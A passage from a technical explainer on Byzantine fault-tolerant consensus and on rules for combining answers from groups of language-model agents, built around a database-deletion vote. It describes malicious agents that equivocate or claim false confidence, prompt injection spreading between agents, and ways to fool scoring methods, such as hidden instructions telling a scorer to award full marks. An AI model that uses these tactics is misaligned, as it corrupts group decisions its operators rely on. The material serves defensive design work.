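| Byzantine, with signatures | Tolerates any number of faults | 3*f* + 1 |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 |

Signatures therefore do not reduce the number of agents needed on a partly synchronous network. Castro and Liskov explain why. Since *f* agents may never reply, the group must be able to act after *n* − *f* replies. But the missing agents may be compliant and merely slow, in which case all *f* Byzantine agents are among those that did reply. The compliant replies must still outnumber the Byzantine ones, so *n* − 2*f* must be greater than *f*, and *n* must be greater than 3*f*. With seven agents, two of them Byzantine, the group acts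 on five replies, at least three of which come from compliant agents. With six agents, it would have to act on four replies, and two of those could come from the Byzantine agents, leaving no compliant majority.

### Quorums of five and of three

The company's quorum must be exactly five of its seven agents. It can be at most 7 − 2 = 5, because the company must still be able to reach it when two agents stay silent. Any two quorums must also have a compliant agent in common. Two groups of five share at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 agents, and at most two of those are Byzantine. A quorum of four would be too small, because two groups of four might share only one agent, and that agent could be Byzantine.

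The shared agent prevents contradictory decisions. For one quorum to approve the deletion and another to reject it, at least one compliant agent would have to vote both ways, which compliant agents don't do.

A group of four agents with one Byzantine member needs a quorum of three. Any two quorums share at least two agents, at least one of which is compliant. The group can still reach three votes if one agent is silent. An eighth agent would not help the company, because eight agents still tolerate only two Byzantine members and the quorum rises to six.

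Overlapping quorums don't ensure that every agent learns of a decision. Agent 7's double message never produced a quorum for rejection, so the group did not make two opposite decisions, but only agents 1 to 3 saw a quorum for approval. The agents need to exchange messages again before any of them changes the database, to make sure that enough of them know the result.

A quorum of five also guarantees that at least three compliant agents voted for the deletion, but those three could be wrong. If they misread the same log and two malicious agents vote with them, the deletion reaches five votes. Guarding against that takes additional votes.

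### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, phase by phase

Castro and Liskov's protocol, usually shortened to PBFT, keeps an identical numbered list of requests on several machines. The company could use it to record the votes. Each agent's language model runs alongside a replica, an ordinary deterministic program that holds a copy of the list. One replica, the primary, proposes the order of the entries, and the other six are backups. Suppose agent 1's replica is the primary and agent 4 wants to record its vote.

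1. **Request.** Agent 4 sends its signed vote to the primary.
2. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the vote the next free number, say 12, and sends this proposal to the six backups. A backup accepts it only if the signatures are valid and it has not already accepted a different entry 12 from this primary.
3. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts the proposal tells all the other replicas. A replica regards the entry as prepared once it holds the proposal and 2*f* = 4 matching messages from different backups. Together with the primary, that makes a quorum of five, so no other vote can become entry 12 under this primary.
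4. **Commit.** Each replica for which the entry is prepared tells all the others. Once a replica has 2*f* + 1 = 5 matching commit messages, counting its own, it records the vote, after dealing with entries 1 to 11.
5. **Reply.** The replicas report back to agent 4, which waits for *f* + 1 = 3 identical replies. At least one of them must come from a compliant replica.

In a group of four, the corresponding numbers are two prepare messages, three commits and two replies.

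The commit phase protects the entry if the primary fails. After the prepare phase, a replica has proof that entry 12 is settled under this primary, but the other replicas may not have that proof yet. If the primary then failed, a new primary might receive reports only from replicas that had missed the exchange, and assign number 12 to another vote. Once five replicas have sent commit messages, at least three compliant replicas have the entry prepared. A new primary must collect reports from five replicas before it takes over, and any five of the seven include at least one of those three.

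The backups replace a primary when a request takes too long. Each backup starts a timer when it receives a request and calls for the next primary in a fixed rotation if the time runs out. One or two Byzantine backups can't force a change, since that takes at least three replicas. Byzantine replicas can hold the primary's role for at most two turns in a row. The waiting time doubles after each failed change, so the group eventually waits long enough for a slow network. A badly chosen time limit can delay a decision but can't make two replicas record different votes.

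Agent 7 can still submit both an approval and a rejection, but both now appear in one list, in the same order at every compliant replica. A simple rule, such as counting only an agent's first vote, therefore gives all of these replicas the same total.

For each entry, seven replicas exchange 6 pre-prepare messages, 36 prepare messages and 42 commit messages, 84 in all. Four replicas exchange 24. A group of *n* replicas exchanges 2*n*(*n* − 1) messages, so doubling a large group roughly quadruples the traffic, and replacing a primary takes even more. In *HotStuff* (2018), a protocol designed with blockchains in mind, both kinds of traffic grow only in proportion to the size of the group. With seven agents the difference hardly matters, because the messages are short and ordinary code handles them, while forming each vote takes at least one call to a language model. A file service that Castro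 and Liskov built on their protocol ran only 3% slower than a standard one without replication.

They achieved part of that speed by replacing most signatures with message authentication codes, which a computer can produce about a thousand times faster. The recipient can use such a code to check who sent a message, but can't use it to prove this to a third party. The company may have to prove to the outside operator what its agent sent, so the votes should carry signatures.

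### When some faults are milder than others

PBFT treats every fault as the worst possible one. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *Basilic*, get more out of the same group by sorting faulty members into three kinds. A deceitful member sends conflicting messages that could make others disagree, but otherwise follows the protocol. A benign member never sends such messages, though it may crash or send outdated ones. A Byzantine member may do anything. With *t* Byzantine, *d* deceitful and *q* benign members, a partly synchronous group can reach agreement only if

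*n* > 3*t* + *d* + 2*q*.

Seven agents can therefore tolerate two Byzantine members, one faulty member of each kind, or two deceitful and two benign ones. The last combination has four faulty agents out of seven. The quorum must be greater than (*n* + *d* + *t*)/2 and no greater than *n* − *q* − *t*, so it is five in all three cases.

Deceitful members add less to the number of agents needed because they leave evidence. Members sign their messages and compare what they have received, and two conflicting messages signed by the same member prove fraud. The protocol then expels the sender and continues with a smaller quorum.

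If an outage at the outside company silences agents 6 and 7, the other five can still agree even if two of them equivocate. But to rely on this, the company has to know in advance which kinds of fault to expect. A hijacked agent might equivocate today and fall silent tomorrow, which makes it fully Byzantine under these definitions. The formula also counts an agent as deceitful only if it sends conflicting messages, so an agent that tells everyone the same lie about the backup does not count.

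### What an agreed record can protect

In an agent system, these protocols can guarantee that all compliant replicas hold the same votes, approvals and actions in the same order, but they can't guarantee that the entries are true. Lamport and colleagues made the same point about sensors. If a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless reading, a protocol can only make every processor use that same reading.

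Castro and Liskov faced a small version of this problem. Their file service records when each file last changed, but replicas that read their own clocks would record slightly different times. So the primary proposes a time, and the replicas agree on it along with the request. An agent system can likewise run the model once and record its output as data. But a faulty primary might propose a wrong value, so the replicas need a fixed way to check it. They can check a time against earlier entries, but they have no such check for a model's judgement about the database.

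Running the same model on every replica and comparing the answers doesn't solve this, because fault-free copies may differ even when the program always takes the most probable fragment of text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server handles several users' requests together, and that the number of requests in a batch can change the order in which it adds up numbers. Because the computer rounds at every step, a different order can give a slightly different total, which can change the fragment chosen when two are almost equally probable. These differences are rare. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports a few in thousands of answers from OpenAI's service, clustered at a small number of positions in the text. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Two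 servers are therefore most likely to disagree when the model is undecided, as it would be in a close decision about the database.

Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so reduces throughput. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical output from 1,000 runs of a model with 8 billion parameters, but lost about 61.5% of the server's throughput.

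*Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that an agent whose reasoning differs from the others' may be online, authorised and correct. A group that automatically treated a dissenting agent as Byzantine would sometimes expel the only member that had noticed a problem.

Chu goes further and concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents, because their output is random, their reasoning is opaque and the number of compromised agents can grow over time. That conclusion is too strong for the record of votes, which is kept by ordinary code, but the concern about a growing number of compromised agents is sound. If a planted instruction spreads from agent 6 to agents 7 and 3, and all three can tamper with their replicas, the group has more faulty members than it can tolerate, without any warning. The company can reduce this risk by running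 each replica where its agent can't alter it. A hijacked agent could then cast a bad vote but could not send two versions of it.

### When a trusted coordinator is enough

Replication works for a service because every machine carries out each request on its own copy of the data. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) note in *LogAct* that agents act on outside systems, which exist in only one copy. If seven replicas each paid the same invoice, the supplier would receive seven payments. *LogAct* also notes that the voters in an ordinary replication protocol settle the order of commands and do not judge whether a command is permissible.

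Their own design, built at Meta, uses a trusted shared log. An agent must record each intended action in the log before taking it. Voters, which may be fixed rules or language models, read the entry and add their votes. A small deterministic program counts the votes and writes "commit" or "abort", and a separate program carries out only the actions marked "commit". The second program runs generated code, so it has no access to the voters and no permission to write votes.

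Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the design on a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Attacks on an older model succeeded in 48.2% of cases without protection and in 1.4% with a rule-based voter, but the rules also blocked legitimate work. Adding a language-model voter that could overrule them restored the model's usefulness to within 3% of its original level, though tasks took 82% longer. The researchers had derived the rules from that model's runs on the benchmark, so unfamiliar attacks would probably succeed more often.

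Conditions can change between the vote and the action. The agents may vote to delete a database because they find no live queries at noon, and a service may connect to it five minutes later. The approved action should therefore contain its own check, for example "delete the database only if nothing is connected to it".

The company owns the database, so it could give the deletion credentials to a simple coordinator of this kind instead of to agent 1. The coordinator would be a small program that collects the signed votes, counts one per agent and publishes the list. Equivocation would then achieve nothing, because only the vote that reaches the coordinator counts.

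A trusted counter also lowers the number of agents needed. Two bad agents can't outvote three good ones, so 2*f* + 1 = 5 agents are enough, provided that the other three all give the right answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses this smaller number on the grounds that model errors are like crashes. The comparison is loose, since a mistaken agent still votes and a crashed one doesn't, but 2*f* + 1 agents are still enough for a majority vote with an honest count. For an irreversible deletion, the company might still prefer seven agents and five approvals.

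The coordinator is a single point of failure. Crashes are easy to handle, because three copies running a crash-tolerant protocol can survive the loss of one. An attacker taking control of the coordinator is much worse, because the attacker can then ignore the votes altogether. The coordinator should therefore be a short program with no language model, running on a machine that none of the agents can reach.

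A Byzantine protocol is worth its complexity when several organisations need a common record and none will let another keep it. But it protects them from one another only if no organisation runs more than *f* of the replicas. In the database vote, the company runs five of the seven replicas, which is a quorum by itself, so PBFT would protect the company from the outside operator but would not protect the operator from the company. Tolerating one dishonest organisation takes at least four organisations with a replica each. Two organisations can get about as much protection with far less work if they use signed votes and each keep a copy of the log.

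An organisation that does need such a protocol should use an established implementation and keep it up to date, because even experts get the details wrong. *Agora* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that found 15 previously unknown logic bugs in widely used consensus software. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents and computer-checked proofs to examine published protocols that guard only against crashes, and found four new flaws. One arises when a client gets no reply in time and repeats its request under a new identifier. The system may then carry out both copies, and the late one can overwrite a change that somebody else made in between. Agents that retry after a timeout could have the same problem, so a repeated request should keep its original identifier.

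## Combining the answers of language-model agents

An agreed record gives every agent the same list of answers, but the group still has to turn that list into one result. Counting is enough when each agent answers "approve" or "reject", but it may not be when the answers are explanations or code, or when some agents are much better at the task than others. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several rules for combining such answers and tested them mostly on questions with a known right answer.

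Suppose the company first asks the agents how many services have queried the old database in the last 90 days. The right answer is 3, and agents 1, 2, 4 and 5 find it. Agent 3 misreads a log and answers 2. Agents 6 and 7 are malicious and answer 0, which makes the database look unused. The answer 3 gets four votes, 0 gets two and 2 gets one, so choosing the answer with the most votes gives the right result. A more elaborate rule should do at least as well.

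### Voting on a leader's answer

BlockAgents, which Bei Chen and colleagues published in 2024, keeps a group's results on a blockchain. This is a shared list of records in which each new block contains a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, some agents are workers, which propose answers, and the others are evaluators, which judge them. The procedure runs as follows:

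1. The workers submit their answers.
2. Each evaluator assesses the answers and tries to build a valid block from its assessments and the workers' rewards. The first evaluator to broadcast such a block becomes the leader.
3. The evaluators debate the leader's block over several rounds. If a majority accepts it, it joins the chain.
4. If the block has no majority after a set number of rounds, the group starts again with a new leader.

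Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) say in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* that BlockAgents keeps the effect of poisoned data on accuracy below 3% and the success rate of hidden triggers below 5%. But they describe BlockAgents as a way to protect the training of language models, which does not match Jo and Park's account, so it is unclear what the two figures measure.

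In Luo and colleagues' own design, agents' votes have different weights. The agent that receives the user's question acts as the leader and sends its answer to the others. Each of them writes its own answer, compares the two, and votes 0 if its own is better and 1 otherwise. The leader adds its own weight to the weights of the agents that voted 1. If the sum exceeds two thirds of the total weight, the leader sends the others a proof of the vote. They check the proof and confirm it, and once the confirmations also exceed two thirds, the leader adds its answer to the chain.

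An agent's weight is

*W* = α*A* + β*B*, with α + β = 1,

where *A* is its share of the group's total score for answer quality and *B* is its share of the group's total trust. The weights of all the agents add up to 1.

Suppose agent 1 leads and proposes three, which is the right answer, and agents 2, 4 and 5 support it. With equal weights, these four agents hold 57% of the vote, so the answer fails. If poor results in earlier rounds have cut the weights of agents 6 and 7 to 0.05 each and left the other five with 0.18 each, the same four agents hold 72% and the answer passes.

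However, the leader also sets the weights. If agent 7 leads and gives itself and agent 6 a weight of 0.35 each, the two malicious agents can get the answer zero accepted on their own. In the two algorithms that Luo and colleagues publish, the other agents check the proof of the vote but not the weights.

Weights also change the fault limit. The safety proof assumes that *f* Byzantine agents hold at most *f*/*n* of the weight, as they would with equal votes. With unequal votes, the Byzantine agents' share of the weight matters rather than their number. An attacker who hijacks an agent that has earned a large weight through months of good work may control much more than a seventh of the total weight.

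Most of Luo and colleagues' results come from simulations in which they drew the trust values from a bell curve instead of measuring them. They define security as the probability that the leader's proposal is accepted, which doesn't measure whether the answer is right. Their design raised this probability by 1.2% in a setting where competing designs already succeeded more than 98% of the time.

Their tests with people are more informative. Fifteen volunteers were 20.5% more satisfied with the group's answers than with a single model's, and 8.8% more satisfied than with answers from a group that didn't use the voting procedure. The volunteers also rated instructions for avoiding a collision in 20 road accidents. The group averaged 92.25 points out of 100, while its four models averaged between 86 and 88 on their own. The group's scores also varied much less between accidents. This is good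 evidence for combining several competent models, but none of the four was malicious.

### Scoring every answer at once

Jo and Park point out two weaknesses of relying on a leader. If several malicious agents lead in a row, the group has to start again each time, and every attempt requires slow calls to language models. The group may also accept a mediocre answer, because a leader's proposal passes whenever enough agents have something worse. Among seven agents ranked by the quality of their answers, the third best can win a two-thirds vote and the fourth best can win a majority.

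Their system, DecentLLMs, has no leader:

1. Each worker answers the question without seeing the other workers' answers.
2. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20. The scores cover contradictions of known facts, invented facts, failure to follow the instructions, departures from the context, and faulty logic. A higher score is better on each.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores through a broadcast protocol that prevents equivocation.
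4. For each answer, every evaluator computes the geometric median of all the scores. The answer with the highest result wins.

Each evaluator's five scores are treated as the coordinates of a point. The geometric median is the position with the smallest total distance to all these points. With only one criterion, it is the ordinary median. A dishonest evaluator who reports an extreme score moves an average a long way but the median only a little, so the method works as long as most evaluators are compliant and their scores are fairly close together.

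For example, in one run with ten workers and nine evaluators, a malicious evaluator gave 100 points to a malicious worker and 0 to everyone else. The eight compliant evaluators gave the best answer between 66 and 100 points. The zero would have lowered that answer's plain average to 78.9, but its score by the geometric median was 88.2, and it won. The malicious worker finished last with 28.5.

The compliant evaluators were not very good judges, though. A wrong answer scored 83.0, ahead of a right one with 80.4, and another right answer scored only 55.6. The geometric median limits the influence of evaluators that lie, but it can't correct an error that most evaluators make.

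Jo and Park added increasing numbers of malicious evaluators to a group of eight compliant ones. The group still chose a right answer with six malicious evaluators, but chose the malicious worker's answer with seven. With three or more, some compliant workers ranked below the malicious one. This was an easy case because the malicious answers contained advertisements and altered numbers. A subtler wrong answer would have started with a higher score.

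On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs was right 71% of the time, against 64% for a two-thirds vote on a leader's answer and 50% for a majority vote. Jo and Park did not run the leader-based systems but assumed that the leader always proposed the worst answer that could still pass, so the two lower scores are worst cases rather than typical results. The workers were small open models with at most 27 billion parameters, but the evaluators included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and a user with access to those models could have asked one of them the question directly.

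### Following the most confident agent

A group can measure how sure each agent is of its own answer instead of having agents judge one another. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, confidence-probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT), which has two ways of measuring confidence.

In the prompt-level probe, the instructions tell the agent to end its answer with a confidence between 0.00 and 1.00, which a program then extracts.

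The hidden-level probe reads the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a model represents every fragment of text as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the models Zheng and colleagues used. The probe takes one layer, averages the lists for all the fragments of the answer, and compresses the result to 256 numbers. Logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, turns these into a probability that the answer is right. Zheng and colleagues trained the formula on answers marked as right or wrong. It then correctly classified about 85% of new answers to school mathematics problems, and 93% to 95% of answers to a set of safety questions that test whether a model refuses harmless requests.

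The group combines its answers in two stages. First, each agent compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident. Then the group selects

*R* = arg max over *r* of ( (1/|*Aᵣ*|) Σ *Cᵢ* , |*Aᵣ*| ),

where *Aᵣ* is the set of agents that now support answer *r*, the sum runs over those agents, and *Cᵢ* is the confidence of agent *i*. In words, the answer with the highest average confidence wins, and the number of supporters only breaks ties. Despite its name, the method is therefore not really a weighted vote. One agent with a confidence of 0.96 beats six agents with 0.95.

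In the database question, suppose agents 1, 2, 4 and 5 report confidences of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.90, agent 3 reports 0.70, and agents 6 and 7 both claim 1.00. In the first stage, all five company agents adopt the attackers' answer, zero. The rule would choose zero even without that stage, because the average confidence is 1.00 for zero, 0.86 for three and 0.70 for two. The plain count, by contrast, chose the correct answer, three.

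### Six bad agents out of seven

Zheng and colleagues nevertheless report striking results in groups with one good agent and six that they call malicious. They tested several networks. In a complete network, every agent receives messages from every other. In a chain, each receives messages only from its neighbours, and in a star, all messages pass through the centre. The table gives some of their results, in per cent.

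| Task and network | Probe | Agents right before | Agents right after | Group answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, complete | Prompt-level | 70.0 | 90.0 | 90 |
| Mathematics, complete | Hidden-level | 14.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Mathematics, chain | Hidden-level | 14.3 | 42.9 | 100 |
| Safety, complete | Prompt-level | 25.7 | 30.0 | 30 |
| Safety, complete | Hidden-level | 14.3 | 100 | 100 |
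| Safety, star with a bad centre | Prompt-level | 17.1 | 4.3 | 20 |

Six out of seven is far more than the third that classical theory allows, and Zheng and colleagues present their results as exceeding that limit. The results do not refute the limit, because it applies to the worst that Byzantine agents can do.

The faulty behaviour in these tests was very mild. The "malicious" agents were just weaker models (GPT-3.5 Turbo next to GPT-4o mini, or Llama 3 next to Llama 3.1). They tried to answer correctly, reported their confidence as instructed and did not equivocate. They were also often right. In the first row of the table, 70% of the answers were right before the agents exchanged anything, so even if the good agent solved every problem, the six others must have been right about 65% of the time.

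Each task had only ten problems, which Zheng and colleagues picked to separate the strong model from the weak one. The initial accuracy in the hidden-level results was 14.3%, or one in seven, as expected if the good agent solved all ten problems and the other six solved none.

The problems also had right answers, which gives a confidence probe something to detect. No such feature distinguishes a loyal general's order from a traitor's.

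The experiment does show that a model's internal calculations can reveal which of several unreliable answers to trust. To use them, an operator needs access to those calculations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The company could run the probe on agents 1 to 5 if they use open models. The outside company would have to run it on agents 6 and 7, and could report false scores.

### Discarding the worst answers

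Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring what an agent claims about itself. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), adapts an older technique for numbers. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues studied approximate agreement in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986). Each participant starts with a number, and the nonfaulty participants must end with numbers that are close together and within the range of the numbers they started with.

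Suppose seven thermometers report 0, 20, 21, 21, 22, 23 and 500 degrees, and at most two are faulty. Each participant discards the two lowest and two highest readings and averages the other three, which gives about 21.3. A faulty reading can survive only if it lies between two readings from nonfaulty thermometers, where it can do little harm. The filter that rescued Anand and Pappas's groups of language-model agents works the same way.

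*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) extends the technique to networks in which participants hear only from their neighbours. Each participant discards up to *F* of the highest values above its own and up to *F* of the lowest values below it.

Written answers have no natural order, so SAC gives them one. Every agent first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. Then the agents repeat four steps:

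1. **Broadcast.** Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. **Score.** Each agent scores the answers it receives. Its instructions are to solve the problem itself and then compare. If the model returns something other than a number, the score is 0.5.
3. **Filter.** Each agent looks at the answers that it scored below its own, and discards the *F* lowest of them. If there are fewer than *F*, it discards them all.
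4. **Refine.** Each agent sees its own answer and the remaining ones with their scores, and writes a new answer. Its instructions are to prefer high scores but to keep its own answer if it believes that answer is correct.

With *n* agents and *T* rounds, this takes *n*(1 + 2*T*) calls to a language model, assuming an agent scores all the answers it has received in a single call. Each agent makes one call for its first answer, then one for scoring and one for refining in every round. Lee and colleagues ran six rounds with seven agents, which takes 91 calls per question, compared with seven for a plain count of the agents' answers.

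The method also depends on which agents receive each other's messages. Suppose agents 1 to 3 all exchange messages with each other, and so do agents 4 to 7, but only one link joins the two clusters. If the agent at one end of that link discards the message it receives from the other end, its cluster gets no information from the other cluster.

LeBlanc and colleagues measure a network's resistance to this with a property called *r*-robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one group contains a member with at least *r* neighbours outside that group. The two clusters above are only 1-robust. In a complete network of *n* agents, *r* is *n*/2 rounded up, so seven agents give an *r* of four.

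Lee and colleagues require *r* to be at least *F* + 1, so a complete network of seven, where *r* is four, allows an *F* of up to three. If every agent discards *F* messages, *r* falls by at most *F*, so the network is still 1-robust. At least one agent's answers can then reach all the others, directly or through other agents. This guarantees that information can spread, but not that it is correct, since that agent could be malicious. Lee and colleagues do not guarantee agreement either, so an *F* of three out of seven does not conflict with the 3*f* + 1 bound.

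### One round by hand

The table shows the filter applied to the database question, with invented scores. Lee and colleagues count mistaken agents as Byzantine, so *F* = 3 here (agents 3, 6 and 7). The last two columns show two versions of agent 3, one with low confidence in its answer and one with high confidence.

| Agent and answer | Scores from agent 1 | Scores from agent 3, unsure | Scores from agent 3, overconfident |
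|---|---|---|---|
| 1: three | 0.90 (own) | 0.90 | 0.30, discarded |
| 2: three | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.35, discarded |
| 3: two | 0.40, discarded | 0.30 (own) | 0.95 (own) |
| 4: three | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40, discarded |
| 5: three | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 6: zero | 0.10, discarded | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7: zero | 0.20, discarded | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Agent 1 gives its own answer a score of 0.90 and scores four others lower. It discards the lowest three, which are the wrong ones. The three remaining answers match its own, so it keeps its answer. If agents 2, 4 and 5 score the answers similarly, four agents finish the round with the right answer. The malicious agents' claims of full confidence have no effect because the other agents don't ask for them.

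Agent 3 is the difficult case. The first of two properties Lee and colleagues state is that every answer an agent keeps will score at least as high, in that agent's judgement, as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, meaning one that is neither mistaken nor malicious.

This is true for a reliable agent. If it keeps an answer that it scored below its own, it must already have discarded *F* answers that scored no higher than the one it kept. At most *F* of its neighbours are Byzantine, so at least one of these *F* + 1 answers comes from a reliable agent, and the kept answer scored at least as high as that one. If the kept answer scored at least as high as the agent's own, it again scored at least as high as a reliable agent's answer, because the agent itself is reliable.

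The argument fails for a mistaken agent, because the filter only removes answers that score below the agent's own. When agent 3 is unsure, it scores its own answer 0.30. No answer scores lower, so it keeps them all, including two malicious answers at 0.50, although the lowest score it gave a reliable agent is 0.80. The property is therefore false in this case. The damage is probably small, since the right answers are still at the top of the list that agent 3 sees when it refines its own answer.

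The overconfident version is worse. Its scores are wrong, even though they satisfy the property. Agent 3 marks down every answer that contradicts its misreading, discards three right answers, and keeps one right answer and both malicious ones. Lee and colleagues name this as a key way for their method to fail, because an overconfident faulty agent discards the answers that could have corrected it.

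### When a liar claims full confidence

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT on 30 common-sense questions. Of the seven agents, four ran on GPT-5, two ran on the weaker GPT-4o, and one was a liar that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On a complete network, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% under CP-WBFT but stayed at 69.5% under SAC.

These averages include the liar, so even six perfect agents would have brought the group to only 85.7%. The contrast is just as clear without the liar, as the GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% under CP-WBFT but only from 83% to 82% under SAC. Some of that stability is luck, because their accuracy under SAC dropped to 67% after the first round and was 70% after the fifth, then returned to 83% after the sixth and final round.

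The results were similar with a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Four agents using it faced three liars on problems from a mathematics competition. All four solved every problem on their own, but after six rounds with the liars their accuracy was 10% under CP-WBFT and 93.3% under SAC. A simple majority vote on the seven agents' first answers would have done better than either method, since four of the seven were right every time.

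Discussion helped more when the compliant agents were weaker. On 500 mathematics problems, with small open models and one liar on a complete network, accuracy rose from 68% to 72% for the stronger agents and from 42% to 55% for the weaker ones. A majority vote after the last round was right 74.4% of the time. In their tables, Lee and colleagues compare SAC only with CP-WBFT, so the results do not show how much of that gain a vote on the first answers would have achieved.

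The attack was also a much harder test for CP-WBFT than for SAC. The liar claimed full confidence, which SAC ignores, and sent an old answer to an unrelated question, which a capable model should easily reject. An attacker who knew the group used SAC would instead write a plausible wrong solution, or hide an instruction in the answer telling the scoring model to award a 1.0. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this attack, groups of seven or nine agents, and single answers without tools or longer conversations.

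### Which rule for which task

None of these rules helps when most of the compliant agents make the same mistake. If their errors are reasonably independent, the choice of rule depends mainly on how the group can recognise a good answer.

| Task | Suitable rule | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Code with tests, or a proof that a program can check | Run the check and take any answer that passes | The check covers everything that matters |
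| Short answers that either match or don't | Separate answers, one vote each | The right answer gets more votes than any wrong one |
| Measurements and estimates | The median, or an average without the extremes | Most agents are close to the truth |
| Long texts and plans | Several evaluators and a geometric median, as in DecentLLMs | Most evaluators are compliant and can judge the work |
| Agents of very unequal ability under one operator | The hidden-level probe from CP-WBFT | Access to the models' internals and a supply of marked answers |
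| Repeated tasks whose results become known later | Votes weighted by past results | A trusted program sets the weights, and faulty agents hold less than a third of them |
| Agents with no trusted place to count votes | SAC | The agents can judge each other's answers |

Checking answers with a program is by far the best option where it is possible. One sound agent is then enough, even if the other six are malicious, because their wrong answers fail the check. The company's factual question belongs in this row, since a short query on the complete access log would count the services without any agents or a vote.

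Agents' stated confidence should be recorded, but it shouldn't affect the result if any agent might have a reason to lie. Most groups should begin with separate answers and one vote each, and add a more complicated method only if it gives better results on their own tasks.

### When nobody can check the answer

No row of the table fits the question "Is it safe to delete this database?" well. The company has no collection of similar deletions labelled safe or unsafe, so it cannot train a probe or calculate weights. Evaluators would be as uncertain as the workers. Stated confidence also seems to be a poor guide to questions of judgement. With the prompt-level probe on a complete network, Zheng and colleagues' system got 90% of the mathematics problems right but only 30% of the safety questions.

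The company can narrow the question by first checking the parts it can. A program can count recent queries and compare dates with the retention policy, and a test restore shows whether the backup works. The agents then need to judge only what is left, such as whether anyone might need the data for a purpose the policy doesn't mention.

For that remaining judgement, each agent should have one vote of equal weight. The agents in *Can AI Agents Agree?* often failed to agree even on an arbitrary number, so there is little reason to let agents negotiate the result. The company should still read the reasons behind a minority vote. If agent 4 rejects the deletion because an annual audit needs the records, somebody can check whether it does, and if agent 4 is right, the records should be kept despite the five approvals.

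The company can also replace the deletion with a step it can undo. If it blocks all access to the database for a month but keeps the data, any service that still depends on the database will fail while access can still be restored. A month won't reveal a need that comes up once a year, so the company should keep an archived copy until the next audit is over.

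## When compliant agents are wrong together

A quorum of five can still approve a bad deletion if two malicious agents vote with three compliant ones that share a mistake. Agents 1, 2 and 3 might all read a usage log whose collector stopped working four months ago, find no queries in the last 90 days, and approve the deletion along with the malicious agents, 6 and 7. The company then deletes a database its customers still use, even though the group had no more than the two Byzantine agents it can tolerate.

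How often this happens depends on whether the three errors have separate causes. Suppose each of the five company agents wrongly approves one bad deletion in ten. If their errors are independent, three or more agents approve the same bad deletion in about 0.9% of cases. If they err only because they all trust the same log, and the log is wrong one time in ten, all five approve it in 10% of cases.

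### Separate programs with the same bugs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. The method depends on the versions failing independently. If two versions fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, both should fail on only one in a million.

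Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that programs written independently fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were instructed not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases.

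Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But more than one program failed on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so that independent failures would have produced. On two cases, eight programs failed. One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first.

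About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and the students named similar parts as the most difficult. They also suggest that testing may remove unusual mistakes first and leave the common ones. If so, a company that tunes all its agents on the same test cases may be left with mostly shared errors. Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing the result, since it came from one problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines.

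In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They used each of 23 models to write a program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The same few bugs recurred across languages and across agents from different companies. Ron and colleagues traced most of these bugs to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had thought clear.

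Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 per million cases for a single program to 131 for a group. Two thirds of the groups never failed. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once in a million cases, so shared bugs removed most of the expected benefit.

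### How often language models share mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

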